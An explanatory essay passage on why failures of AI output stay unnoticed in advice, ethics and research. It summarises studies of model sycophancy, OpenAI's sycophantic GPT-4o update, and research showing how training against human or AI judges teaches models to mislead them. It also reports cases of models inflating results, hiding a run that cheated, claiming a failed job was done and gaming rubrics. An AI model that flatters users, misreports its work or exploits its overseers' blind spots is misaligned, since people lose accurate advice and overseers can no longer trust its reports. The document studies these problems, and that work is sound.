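The calculation favors the company by assuming that everyone can tell whether a decision succeeded and that conditions stay the same for four decades. A bad enough plan will still fail quickly and obviously. The quiet failures are plans somewhat worse than the alternatives.

Experienced people could judge the plans, but Kahneman and Klein argue that experience produces reliable intuition only where the environment is regular enough to learn from and gives prompt feedback. A burning building usually shows early signs of collapse, and a fire commander who has seen many fires can learn to recognize them. A stock trader has no such signs to learn, since any public information that predicted the price would already be reflected in it. Poker players can learn despite the role of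 chance, because the game has stable odds and they can play thousands of hands.

Kahneman and Klein cite Philip Tetlock's 2005 study, in which highly educated and experienced experts forecast long-term political events no better than untrained newspaper readers. They attribute this to the complexity of large historical developments, which they think makes forecasting so far ahead impossible. If they are right, a more experienced overseer will not be much better at judging plans that depend on such forecasts.

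Experts may also be good at one part of a job and poor at another, which Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise. A financial analyst may be good at judging whether a firm will prosper but not whether its shares are underpriced. Both the experts and the people watching them find it hard to see where the skill ends. An overseer who reliably catches errors in a plan's budget may therefore feel just as sure when judging its forecast of the market in 2032.

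Luck makes this worse by producing impressive records. If 1,000 advisers each guess at random on five yes-or-no questions, about 31 of them will get all five right. Kahneman and Klein warn that such lucky people are prone to an illusion of skill. The public record exaggerates the effect because, as Hogarth and colleagues point out, failed entrepreneurs disappear from view and journalists looking for the secret of success study successful businesses. An overseer who compares an AI system's plan with what famous companies did sees only the survivors, so a bold plan that ruined ten companies and enriched one may look very good.

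Some strategic judgments do have a delayed ground truth, which means they can be checked only after events play out. If a memo predicts that a rival will cut its prices by June, anyone can look in June. Forecasting contests work this way. The check requires a definite claim, because almost any outcome fits a prediction that "competition may intensify". Even then, a correct prediction does not prove that the memo's recommendation was right. The rival may cut its prices as predicted, but the recommended response may lose more money than doing nothing would have.

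### Ethics: nobody agrees on who decides

A woman asks an AI system whether to move her father, who has dementia and keeps falling, into a care home against his wishes. The system recommends the move, and the overseer approves the answer. Six months later, the father has had no falls, but he is miserable. The outcome came fairly soon and clearly resulted from the move, and nobody disputes the facts. Still, one doctor says the advice was right because he is safe, while another says it was wrong because he had a right to refuse. Watching him for another six months could leave them no closer to agreement.

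Advice and strategy can fail quietly because people lack information about what happened or why. With writing and ethics, people could have all the information they want and still disagree about whether there was a failure.

Overseers usually fall back on the opinion of respected people. Kahneman and Klein explain that in fields that keep no scores, researchers identify experts mostly by asking their colleagues. They require both that the colleagues agree and that there is evidence their agreement reflects something objective about performance. Firefighters can meet both conditions because they can compare the damage from fires fought under different captains. Moral philosophers agree on some questions, but they have no accepted measure of outcomes to check their agreement against.

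A settled majority may also be wrong. For centuries, most educated people in many societies accepted slavery. A reviewer who approved a defence of it would have agreed with the consensus, and second and third opinions would probably have made them more confident. Nineteenth-century physicists were just as united in believing in the aether, but experiments could correct them. Bowkis and colleagues observe that trial and error corrects mistakes well in fields such as physics, where hypotheses are easy to test, and less well in fields such as psychology. Mistakes in ethics are even harder to correct. Abolitionists had testimony, arguments and facts about suffering, but no measurement that a slaveholder would have had to accept as decisive, and they took generations to prevail.

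Philosophers disagree about whether, when moral opinion changed on questions such as slavery, people discovered a truth they had missed or adopted different standards. Those who think people discovered a truth would say that earlier approvals of slavery were failures all along, but they can't say for certain which of today's settled opinions are mistaken.

Some ethical failures also surface loudly. Many moral arguments rest on factual claims that people can check, such as the claim that a policy harms nobody. People can also notice when a system condemns a manager's lie but excuses the same lie from an employee without giving a relevant difference. And if a system recommends cruelty for fun, its first readers will object. Wrong answers can last in the remaining cases, where either opinion is divided, so any answer has defenders, or nearly everyone shares the mistake, so nobody objects.

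### How often do people agree?

Several studies from 2026 measured how much people agree about open-ended answers. They used different measures, so their numbers can't be used to rank the fields.

People disagree even when they score tasks that seem to have rules. For *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation in many languages, three people scored the same 300 items. Each pair gave the same score on 46% to 53% of items and came within one point of each other on 78% to 82%. Their scores were far from random, but an item's exact score depended a good deal on who scored it.

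In *AttuneBench* (2026), which tests how well models handle emotional conversations, three people each picked the better of two replies. On average two of them made the same choice 57.6% of the time, when tossing coins would have given 50%. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for such chance agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 1 when people always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. The three pairs of raters had kappas of 0.23, 0.21 and −0.02. The pair with the lowest kappa also differed most in age, sex and mental health, but three raters are far too few to show that these differences caused the disagreement.

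Experts can agree much better when they judge a specific quality. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated 60 items of emotional support from AI models. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.80 on how far a reply soothed the user and 0.69 on how far it reframed the problem, but only 0.40 on endorsement. The last figure is uncertain (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.64), but it matters because endorsement is the closest of the three qualities to sycophancy.

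Specific criteria can still leave out the result that matters most. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu, 2026) tested four AI models on 30 management decisions. The criteria included how actionable the advice was, how well the model justified it and whether it respected the stated constraints. The advice scored higher after people cleared up ambiguities in the questions, and respect for the constraints improved most. A careful reader can judge these qualities from the text, but they don't show whether a company that took the advice would have done well.

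The rate at which raters agree does not show how accurate they are. Suppose one of two replies is better, and each rater independently picks it 70% of the time. Both will be right in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of cases and both wrong in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, so they will agree 58% of the time, almost exactly the *AttuneBench* average. Two raters who independently pick the *worse* reply 70% of the time will also agree in 58% of cases, because the sum is the same. Raters with different tastes can also agree at this rate when neither reply is better.

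Some disagreement is inconsistency. Kahneman and Klein point out that people often judge the same case differently on different occasions. They describe a 1970 study in which 29 clinicians used personality tests to diagnose 861 patients, whose true categories were known from other evidence. The researcher fitted a simple formula to each clinician's judgments and tried it on new cases. The formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it imitated, because it applied the clinician's approach consistently.

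In *M-GATE*, pairs of AI judges gave identical scores 57% to 61% of the time, more often than any pair of human raters. One of the human raters matched the other two on 46% and 53% of items, but matched the AI judges on only 37% to 42%. The AI judges' agreement with one another could mean that they applied the scale more carefully than people did, or that they shared a view of good language that people do not hold.

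### Four ways for a task to be hard to check

A single task can combine several of the difficulties that *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* distinguishes. Suppose an AI system drafts a hospital's plan to shorten its waiting lists.

The plan cites 200 figures from other hospitals. Checking them takes time, because someone has to find each source, but it requires no special insight. If an overseer approves the plan without checking, anyone with a free week could still find any mistakes in the figures. Preparation can make such checks faster. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of a request to name a Dutch footballer. A list of famous ones makes the answer easier to check, though a less famous name would still take some work. The hospital could ask the system to attach the relevant source page for every figure.

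The plan also predicts that waiting times will fall by a fifth within two years. The hospital can't check this today, however much it spends, and it has to decide whether to use the same system for its next plan before it knows the result.

The prediction comes from a statistical model of patient flow, which only a specialist can assess. Here the hospital can pay for a better opinion, if the specialist is really skilled. Kahneman and Klein cite a 1992 review by the psychologist James Shanteau, who found expertise among accountants, test pilots, mathematicians and livestock judges, but poor performance among experienced stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges and people who select staff. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. Auditors, for instance, may be skilled at judging hard data such as unpaid invoices but much less skilled at spotting signs of fraud. A professional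 title is therefore weak evidence that someone can check a particular claim. A better test is whether the person has made many similar judgments and promptly found out which were wrong.

Finally, the plan moves working-age patients ahead of retired ones, because they lose wages while they wait. People don't agree on whether this is fair. With more money, more time and better specialists, the hospital would learn more about the consequences, such as how much pain the older patients would suffer, and this would change some people's minds but not everyone's.

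*benchmarking real work*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a related distinction between tasks whose goal is unclear and tasks whose goal is clear but whose success is hard to check. The first three parts of the hospital's plan have clear goals: correct figures, shorter waits and a sound model. For the queue, the staff first have to decide what they want to achieve. If they treat that as a technical question and send it to five more reviewers, they will get five more opinions, and a three-to-two majority could be recorded as though it settled whether the queue was fair.

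## What evidence is there that open-ended failures stay quiet?

Failures that nobody notices go unrecorded, so to count them researchers need an outside measure, such as other people's verdicts, a comparison group or a user's later admission. In one case, an AI checker estimated that about 3% of mathematics answers were wrong, and only a withheld answer key revealed that the real rate was several times higher.

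Advice has no answer key, so researchers have to use weaker measures of correctness. To establish that a failure stayed quiet, they must show both that the output was wrong and that the person who accepted it got no sign of this. A study that finds plenty of bad advice doesn't show the second, since the users might all discover the mistake the next day.

### How often do models side with people who are in the wrong?

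One way to judge advice is to compare it with what other people would have said. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) used this comparison to test 11 AI models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and models from Anthropic, Google and Meta. Overall, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

The researchers looked for what they call social sycophancy, in which a model affirms the user and not just a factual claim. If a user confesses to doing something wrong and the model replies "You did what's right for you", the reply both disagrees with the user and flatters them, so a test that looked only for agreement would miss it.

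| What users described | Cases | Yardstick | People affirmed | Models affirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday questions asking for advice | 3,027 | Answers written by people | 39% | 48% more often |
| Quarrels posted on the forum Reddit | 2,000 | The community's vote that the poster was in the wrong | 0% | 51% |
| Harmful acts, such as forging a signature | 6,560 | The researchers' choice of harmful acts | Not compared | 47% |

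The 48% gap appears to be in percentage points, because the paper's chart shows each model's difference from the human rate of 39%. If so, the models affirmed about 87% of the actions in everyday questions. That rate is not necessarily bad, since many people who ask for advice have sensible plans.

The Reddit posts are a better test of whether the models were wrong. In these posts, people describe a quarrel and ask a community whether they behaved badly. The human rate is zero because the researchers chose only posts in which the community had condemned the poster. Even a wise adviser would sometimes disagree with the community, so the ideal rate is probably above zero, but 51% would be right only if the community were mistaken about half of these posts. Cheng and colleagues also tried other comparisons, including the judgments of paid online workers, and reached similar conclusions.

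The rates for everyday questions and harmful acts exclude answers that took no clear side. For harmful acts, the typical model took a clear side in only 1,432 of 6,560 answers, so a 47% affirmation rate among those means that about one in ten of all answers affirmed the act. The models are also old, and the standards used to judge them mostly reflect the views of English speakers and Reddit users.

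In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations from about a week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chat service. To protect users' privacy, they had language models read the conversations and look for three risks: that the user might come to believe something false, hand over moral judgments to the AI, or let it decide on personal actions such as what to write to a partner. The researchers call these risks "disempowerment potential" because a transcript can show that a conversation might mislead someone but seldom shows whether it did.

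The AI judge and the human raters used a written scale with four levels, from "none" to "severe". The judge came within one level of the human raters more than 95% of the time. This is a lenient test, since a judge that always answered "mild" would be off by more than one level only on the severe cases.

A severe risk of false beliefs was the most common severe problem, appearing in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about health, and less than 1% of those about software development.

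The researchers then looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. In 0.048% of conversations, or about 720, users appeared to have adopted a false belief. In 0.018%, or about 270, they had acted in ways that did not fit their own values. The researchers found no cases for moral judgments.

These counts depend on what users wrote in the same conversation. Someone who sends an AI-written letter to a sister and then loses touch with her has little reason to go back and tell the chatbot, so Sharma and colleagues regard their figures as probably too low. The count of zero for moral judgments is especially hard to interpret, because the method would give that result if such failures never happened or if users never recognized them.

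### Worse advice can get better ratings

In three experiments with 2,405 participants, Cheng and colleagues randomly assigned people to get either a flattering answer or a disapproving one. This provides some of what ordinary advice lacks, because researchers can compare similar groups that got different answers.

In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four quarrels over which the Reddit community had condemned the poster. In the third, they discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with an AI model for eight rounds. Everyone then answered questions on scales from 1 to 7. The table shows how many points higher or lower the flattered group's answers were than the other group's.

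| | Imagined quarrels (804 people) | Imagined quarrels (801 people) | Real quarrels (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willing to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the answer | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likely to come back for advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

The flattered participants were more certain they were right, less inclined to apologize and more satisfied with the advice. When participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 75% of those who had received disapproving answers apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattering ones.

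If these answers are bad advice, users' ratings hide the failure and even reward it. A developer who compared the two versions by quality ratings would see a 9 to 15% improvement and release the flattering one. In the earlier example of a thousand pieces of advice, the record looked too good because failures went unreported, but here the bad advice itself improves the record.

Participants may have missed the problem partly because flattering answers were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, and someone who has just described a quarrel from their own side may not notice that omission. Participants often called the flattering models "objective" or "fair".

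In one of the experiments, the researchers told some participants that the answer came from a person and others that it came from an AI. Those who thought it came from an AI trusted it less and rated it lower, but flattery changed their judgment of the quarrel as much as it changed the other group's.

The evidence that the flattering answers were wrong is stronger for the imagined quarrels, because those answers could be compared with a community verdict. Nobody had judged the real quarrels, and some of those participants were presumably in the right, so for them the disapproving answer was the wrong one. The experiment with real quarrels therefore measures the effect of hearing agreement, whether or not it was deserved.

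None of the experiments had a neutral group, because people tended to read neutral answers as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from disapproval making people more apologetic, not only from flattery making them less so. The researchers also measured people's intentions shortly after they read the advice, and didn't track what happened to the friendships afterward.

Randomization also shows only an average effect. The letters suggest that flattery, compared with disapproval, stopped about one participant in four from apologizing. But half of the flattered participants did apologize, and some of the rest would not have apologized whatever the AI had told them. Neither the researchers nor the participants could tell which letters the flattery had changed.

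Sharma and colleagues found a similar pattern in ordinary use. In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds received a thumbs-up more often than average.

When there were signs that the harm had happened, the share of thumbs-up ratings depended on the type of harm. It was still above average where users had adopted a false belief, but well below average where they had acted against their values or adopted a moral judgment that was not their own.

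This difference fits the conditions for a loud failure. Some users had sent AI-written messages to partners, relatives or people they hoped to date, which led to blocking, rejection and worse arguments. The paper's summaries of these conversations include phrases such as "I regretted it instantly". The recipient's reaction is independent of the AI, often arrives quickly and clearly concerns the message. Most users who had adopted false beliefs kept them. A user who has come to believe in a conspiracy may get no such reaction from other people, or may dismiss it as part of the conspiracy.

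However, the low ratings are partly due to the method. The researchers identified harmful actions and moral judgments in part by looking for expressions of regret, and people who regret following advice naturally rate it poorly. The result suggests that ratings can reflect a failure once the user recognizes it, but the result can't show how often users recognize failures.

The data are also limited because users chose which conversations to rate, each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. Cheng and colleagues' experiments included that comparison but used staged conversations. The two kinds of evidence have different weaknesses, and both indicate that approval is a poor sign of good advice.

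Automated overseers can make a similar mistake. Sharma and colleagues tested a model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, of the kind that stands in for human raters in RLHF. On 360 invented prompts designed to bring out the three risks, the model sometimes preferred the riskier answer.

### A sycophantic update that lasted four days

In April 2025, OpenAI released a sycophantic version of GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, partly because of favourable ratings. OpenAI describes what happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

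The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good. The company also ran an A/B test, comparing the reactions of a small number of users who tried the new version with those of other users. Those who tried it seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was "slightly off", but their concerns were more about tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process. It released the new version based on the good test results, despite the testers' vague unease.

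OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April, and it reached everyone on Friday. Over the next two days, the company monitored how people used the model and what they reported. Besides flattering users, the model was validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about a day. Cheng and colleagues cite a BBC headline describing the update as "dangerously" sycophantic.

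OpenAI does not explain in detail why the problem became obvious so soon after the A/B test had missed it. One likely reason is the number of users. Suppose one user in 1,000 reports an alarming answer. A test with 5,000 users would produce about five reports, which would hardly affect the average rating. A release to ten million users would produce about 10,000 reports of the same problem, even though the average rating could still be favourable.

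The cause was also easy to identify, because everyone got the new version within two days and users could compare it with the one they had been using that week. OpenAI could restore the old version, as Cloudflare's engineers did after their faulty change. There was little need to argue about whether the behaviour was a fault, because OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy.

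These advantages applied to the update as a whole, not to individual answers. Restoring the old model did not show which advice from that weekend had been bad. A user who was encouraged by the model to quarrel with a friend on Saturday, and did, might still have thought the advice was excellent.

The change was also sudden, so users could compare the model before and after. They would not have had such a clear comparison if sycophancy had increased by the same amount over a year of small updates. The episode is therefore a poor guide to how often such problems come to light, since a company can't publish an account of sycophancy it never noticed.

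### Research that looks better than it is

In Redwood Research's April 2026 account of misaligned AI systems, Ryan Greenblatt instead relied on his own later inspection of work he had asked AI models to do. He describes projects that had gone much less well than they seemed to at the time. He thinks models are improving faster at making work look good than at doing it well, especially when the work is hard to check.

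In one case, Greenblatt asked a model to write a set of questions that could be answered only by working through several steps. In its first version, the questions themselves gave away the result of one step. When he asked to see some of the data, the model showed him a neatly formatted sample and mentioned no problem. When he asked whether there were any issues, it immediately identified the flaw.

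In another case, Greenblatt had several AI runs try to raise the same score, then asked a model to combine their approaches. One of the runs had raised its score by cheating. A careful reader could have worked this out from the model's summary, but the summary did not state it. Greenblatt lost time combining and tuning the approaches before he realized. AI reviewers did not reliably catch cheating, because persuasive write-ups sometimes misled them, occasionally even when he had told them exactly what kind of cheating to look for.

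This is one researcher's experience, mostly with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, on harder and longer tasks than most people give to AI models. Greenblatt thinks his way of working makes these problems more common and more visible. He can describe only the failures he eventually found. He expects them to persist most on tasks where experts often disagree.

The research organization Epoch AI has tested models on research tasks with more formal yardsticks. In one experiment, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had to invent a new way to train AI models (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The yardstick was a method from a recent paper by human researchers, which neither model had seen. Each model could use 3,000 hours of processing on specialized chips.

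Adjusted for its slower training, Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gains. Fable's brought no improvement. But both models reported better results than they had achieved, because they had repeated almost identical training runs and benefited from random variation between them. If a useless method's scores have a standard deviation of about one point across runs, the best of ten runs will typically be about 1.5 points above the average, and someone who sees only that run will think the method works.

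The models' transcripts showed that they knew the repetition would inflate their scores. Fable's write-up mentioned it only in passing, and Sol's did not mention it at all. Both also exaggerated how new their methods were. Owen and Bye note that the write-ups were not directly untrue, so an overseer could have checked every statement and still been misled. The reviewers had to examine each result themselves.

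Epoch AI also tests models on its own everyday work, by the standards it applies to employees. In October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The two best models met 65% of the criteria on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The models generally did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that required judgment.

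In a pilot experiment for one of these tasks, GPT-6 Astra had to test other AI models. It limited the length of their output too strictly, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. This was an immediate and obvious sign of a flaw in the experiment, but Astra treated it as an important finding about what the tested models could do. A reader who trusted the write-up would have learned something false.

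Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI repeated the exercise in November with newer models, and none of the six met its standard for employees. The six included the two models in the title, which have the highest scores on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results.

Epoch AI's staff knew the subject well and were looking for mistakes. Their grades therefore show how much a specialist can find wrong with the work, but not how long the same mistakes would go unnoticed in an office where nobody had time to check for them.

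### Does code simply get more scrutiny?

None of these studies compares how often people discover wrong approvals in different fields. Sharma and colleagues' figures for relationships and software show how often risky conversations occur, not how often anyone discovers a mistake.

Combining figures from separate studies would be misleading. Among AI agents' code changes that open-source projects had accepted, 4.5% needed a later fix for a problem they had introduced. Sharma and colleagues found signs of harmful actions in 0.018% of conversations. The code figure comes from following accepted changes for 30 days, while the conversation figure includes millions of harmless exchanges and depends on what users wrote before the chat ended.

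To compare the two directly, researchers would need a set of approved programs and a set of approved pieces of advice. Experts would secretly identify the wrong ones, and the researchers would wait to see how many of the mistakes users discovered. They would have to leave some people with advice they knew was bad, which would be hard to justify for anything important.

Without such a study, we can't rule out that mistakes in code may come to light more often than mistakes in advice mainly because people look harder for them. Programmers write tests, companies pay for monitoring, and researchers audit the benchmarks, but hardly anyone checks a year later how someone's career advice turned out.

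Some of the evidence supports this explanation. Shellshock remained in widely used code for 25 years because nobody had looked in the right place. OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy when it released its sycophantic update. Cheng and colleagues found a great deal of sycophancy once they measured it.

But mistakes in code can also surface when nobody is looking for them. Greenblatt once asked a model to set up some new computers with an existing script. The script failed and printed error messages, but the model reported that the job was done. Greenblatt had not inspected the model's work. He discovered the failure when he tried to use the computers, and he could not do his own work until someone fixed it.

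In another of his examples, he asked a model to rewrite a program so that users could interrupt it while it was running. The model added new versions of many functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because the code they tested had not changed, but a quick check was enough to show that the program did not do what he had asked.

More scrutiny of the same kind may help much less with advice. Cheng and colleagues' participants thought about their own quarrels, discussed them for eight rounds and then answered questions about the quality of the advice, yet they still preferred the flattering version. OpenAI ran automated evaluations on its update, tested it on users and had experts try it, and still approved it.

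Both explanations can be partly true, because the share of mistakes found depends on how often people check and how often checking reveals the mistake. To take invented numbers, suppose people check 90% of wrong programs and 20% of wrong advice, and that checking reveals the mistake in 90% of the programs checked but only 30% of the advice checked. They would then find 81% of the mistakes in code and 6% of those in advice. If they checked advice as often as code, they would find 27% of the mistakes in advice, more than four times as many, but most of the gap with code would remain.

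How often people check their work also depends on what they expect to learn. A programmer who runs a test gets a result in seconds, so it is usually worth running another. A career adviser who calls a former client might hear about a new manager, a divorce and a change in the housing market, all of which make it hard to tell whether the advice helped, and may reasonably decide not to call the next client.

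## Does training against an overseer make failures quieter?

When developers train a model on an overseer's verdicts, mistakes the overseer usually rejects become rarer, while mistakes it usually approves can survive or spread. The overseer may then face fewer mistakes but miss a larger share of them.

### Keeping only what the overseer approves

Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs, of which 600 are right, 300 are plainly wrong and 100 are subtly wrong. The overseer approves 95% of the right outputs, 10% of the plainly wrong ones and 70% of the subtly wrong ones. The developer then trains the model to imitate only the approved outputs. For simplicity, assume that the retrained model produces the same mix of outputs as it was trained to imitate.

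The overseer approves 570 right outputs, 30 plainly wrong ones and 70 subtly wrong ones. The error rate therefore falls from 40% to 15% (100 of 670). A second round with the same overseer lowers it to about 9%.

| | Right | Plainly wrong | Subtly wrong | Share of errors the overseer catches | Wrong and approved, as a share of all outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 30% | 10% | 75% | 10% |
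| After one round | 85.1% | 4.5% | 10.4% | 48% | 7.8% |
| After two rounds | 91.2% | 0.5% | 8.3% | 33% | 5.8% |

The model has clearly improved, but the share of errors the overseer catches has fallen from three in four at the start to one in three after two rounds. The overseer still catches 90% of plain errors and 30% of subtle ones. Its overall rate fell because plain errors have almost disappeared, so nearly all the remaining errors are subtle.

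In this example the developer is right to train on the verdicts, because fewer wrong outputs get through in total. That can change when the task is harder. Each round multiplies the share of each kind of output by

approval rate for that kind / average approval rate.

In the first round, the overseer approves 67% of all outputs on average but 70% of subtle errors, so subtle errors become slightly more common. If instead only 10% of the outputs are right, 60% are plainly wrong and 30% are subtly wrong, the same overseer approves only 36.5% on average, and subtle errors nearly double in the first round. After two rounds they make up 60% of all outputs. The total error rate still falls from 90% to 63%, but the share of outputs that are wrong and approved rises from 27% to about 43%.

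A subtly wrong program may still crash in use after the overseer approves it, and training against the overseer does nothing to prevent that. But if users and later reviewers look for the same things as the overseer, they will often miss the same errors.

*Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) reports that filtering unwanted behaviour out of training examples often works surprisingly badly. One of the Google models in the study was confused about the date. Dropping a small set of prompts from its training data did not remove the confusion, but keeping those prompts and replacing their answers with a different model's did. Plain errors may therefore be harder to remove than the table suggests.

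The example also assumes that the overseer stays equally good at judging each kind of output. In RLHF, the overseer is often a second model that has learned to predict people's ratings. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) explains that training moves the first model's outputs further from the ones people rated, so the overseer has to extrapolate. It may then approve errors that it would once have caught.

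### An experiment with human judges

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) used two tasks with known answers to test whether ordinary training could make a model's mistakes harder for people to catch.

In the reading task, the model received a question about a passage of roughly 4,000 words, chose one of two possible answers and argued for it. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, then had three minutes to decide which answer was correct, with the passage in front of them. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge a program, and they could write tests and run it. Evaluators in both tasks earned more for correct verdicts.

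The evaluators judged answers to 250 questions in each task, given by the same model before and after training. They did not know which version had produced an answer, and nobody saw the same question twice. The researchers checked the verdicts against an answer key. The reading key came from three to five people who had worked without a time limit, and the programming key came from an average of 34 tests per problem.

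For the reading task, the researchers trained the model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model learned from people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other from ChatbotArena, a public website where users compare the answers of two models. For programming, there were too few human ratings to learn from, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. They based this on a pilot study in which evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The reward matched the evaluators' verdicts almost as closely as the evaluators matched one another (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63).

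| | Reading, reward model for this task | Reading, general reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval, in percentage points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Share of verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training, evaluators approved more of the models' answers, although the answers were hardly more likely to be correct. In one version of the reading task, the evaluators' verdicts became less accurate than a coin toss. The researchers calculated the false positive rate, which is how often evaluators approved wrong answers, only from questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase in that rate does not come from a change in which questions the model failed.

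The judge in Rajput and colleagues' study missed more errors from more capable models, but Wen and colleagues' evaluators missed more errors even though the model they were evaluating had barely become more capable.

The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so carelessness does not explain the result. The effect was also widespread, since between 71% and 90% of the evaluators, depending on the setup, made more mistakes after the model was trained.

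The evaluators' comments and the models' answers suggest how the models misled them. Before training, the reading model often contradicted itself when it argued for a wrong answer, for example by defending answer A and then giving reasons for answer B. After training, its arguments were more consistent, and it was better at inventing evidence or picking misleading passages from the text. It convinced one evaluator with made-up statistics.

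The trained programming model divided its code into fewer named parts and used more complicated logic. Evaluators found this hard to follow, so they relied on their own tests. Before training, the model's wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, but after training, some passed all three to five. One of these programs passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests. The earlier version's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, yet evaluators could easily find its mistake because the code was clearly laid out.

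### The same models, trained on the right answers

Wen and colleagues also trained models using true correctness as the reward. The reading model earned a reward only when it chose the correct answer, however persuasive its argument, and the programming model only when its program passed every test. Evaluators then judged answers to 160 of the original 250 questions.

Correctness improved, and the false positive rate rose much less than it had in training against an imitation of human judgment. Evaluators' approval rose only slightly or fell. In the reading task, nothing in training rewarded good arguments, so the arguments stayed unconvincing and evaluators often answered that they were unsure. In programming, evaluators became more confident, and their confidence matched the facts better.

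This control is the most informative part of the experiment because only the source of the reward differed, while the tasks and the training method stayed the same. When the reward came from two simple tests, the false positive rate rose by 18 points. Weak test suites like those of SWE-bench Verified could have a similar effect if developers trained on them. The protection came from a reward signal that did not share the evaluators' blind spots, rather than from programming being a well-defined task.

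A developer can often get such a signal for code by writing more tests. The researchers had one for the reading task because other people had already worked out the answers without time pressure. Career advice has no answer key, and users tend to give flattering responses higher ratings.

The experiment's models had about seven billion parameters and were far weaker than current ones. The evaluators worked under strict time limits, and more time or better tools might have helped them. The programming model was also trained only on tests that resembled what people would do, never on human ratings. Still, the study is a rare direct measurement of how training changed real people's ability to find mistakes.

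### When the judge follows a rubric

When an AI judge scores an open-ended answer against a rubric, it checks whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. For a question about chest pain, the criteria might be that the answer mentions a heart attack as a possible cause, lists three warning signs, and advises when to call an ambulance.

This reward can be wrong because the judge credits a criterion that the answer doesn't meet, or because the rubric leaves out something that matters. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied these two problems separately. They trained a small model on medical questions and on science questions, once with a weak judge and once with a strong one. A panel of three more capable models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) scored the answers against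 the same rubrics but did not influence training. On answers from before training, the weak judge matched the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while the strong judge matched it on 92% of both.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected.

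| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | Between 15% and 21%, with no upward trend |
| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | Between 19% and 28%, with no upward trend |

By the end of the medical training with the weak judge, about two thirds of the newly earned credit was undeserved in the panel's view. The true share was probably higher, because the researchers counted only unanimous rejections.

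The weak judge's scores did not show this, because they kept rising until the end of training, long after the panel's scores had levelled off. On HealthBench, a separate set of medical questions with criteria written by physicians, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end.

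The most common mistake, a third of all cases, was accepting an answer that met only part of a criterion. For example, an answer that listed warning signs but never mentioned an ambulance might get credit for both. The strong judge made the same kinds of mistakes in almost the same proportions, but about one seventh as many.

Mahmoud and colleagues found one warning sign that needs no outside judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. While the training was working, the model's behavior with and without the rubric grew more alike. With the weak judges, this trend stalled or reversed around when the panel's scores peaked.

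### What the rubric leaves out

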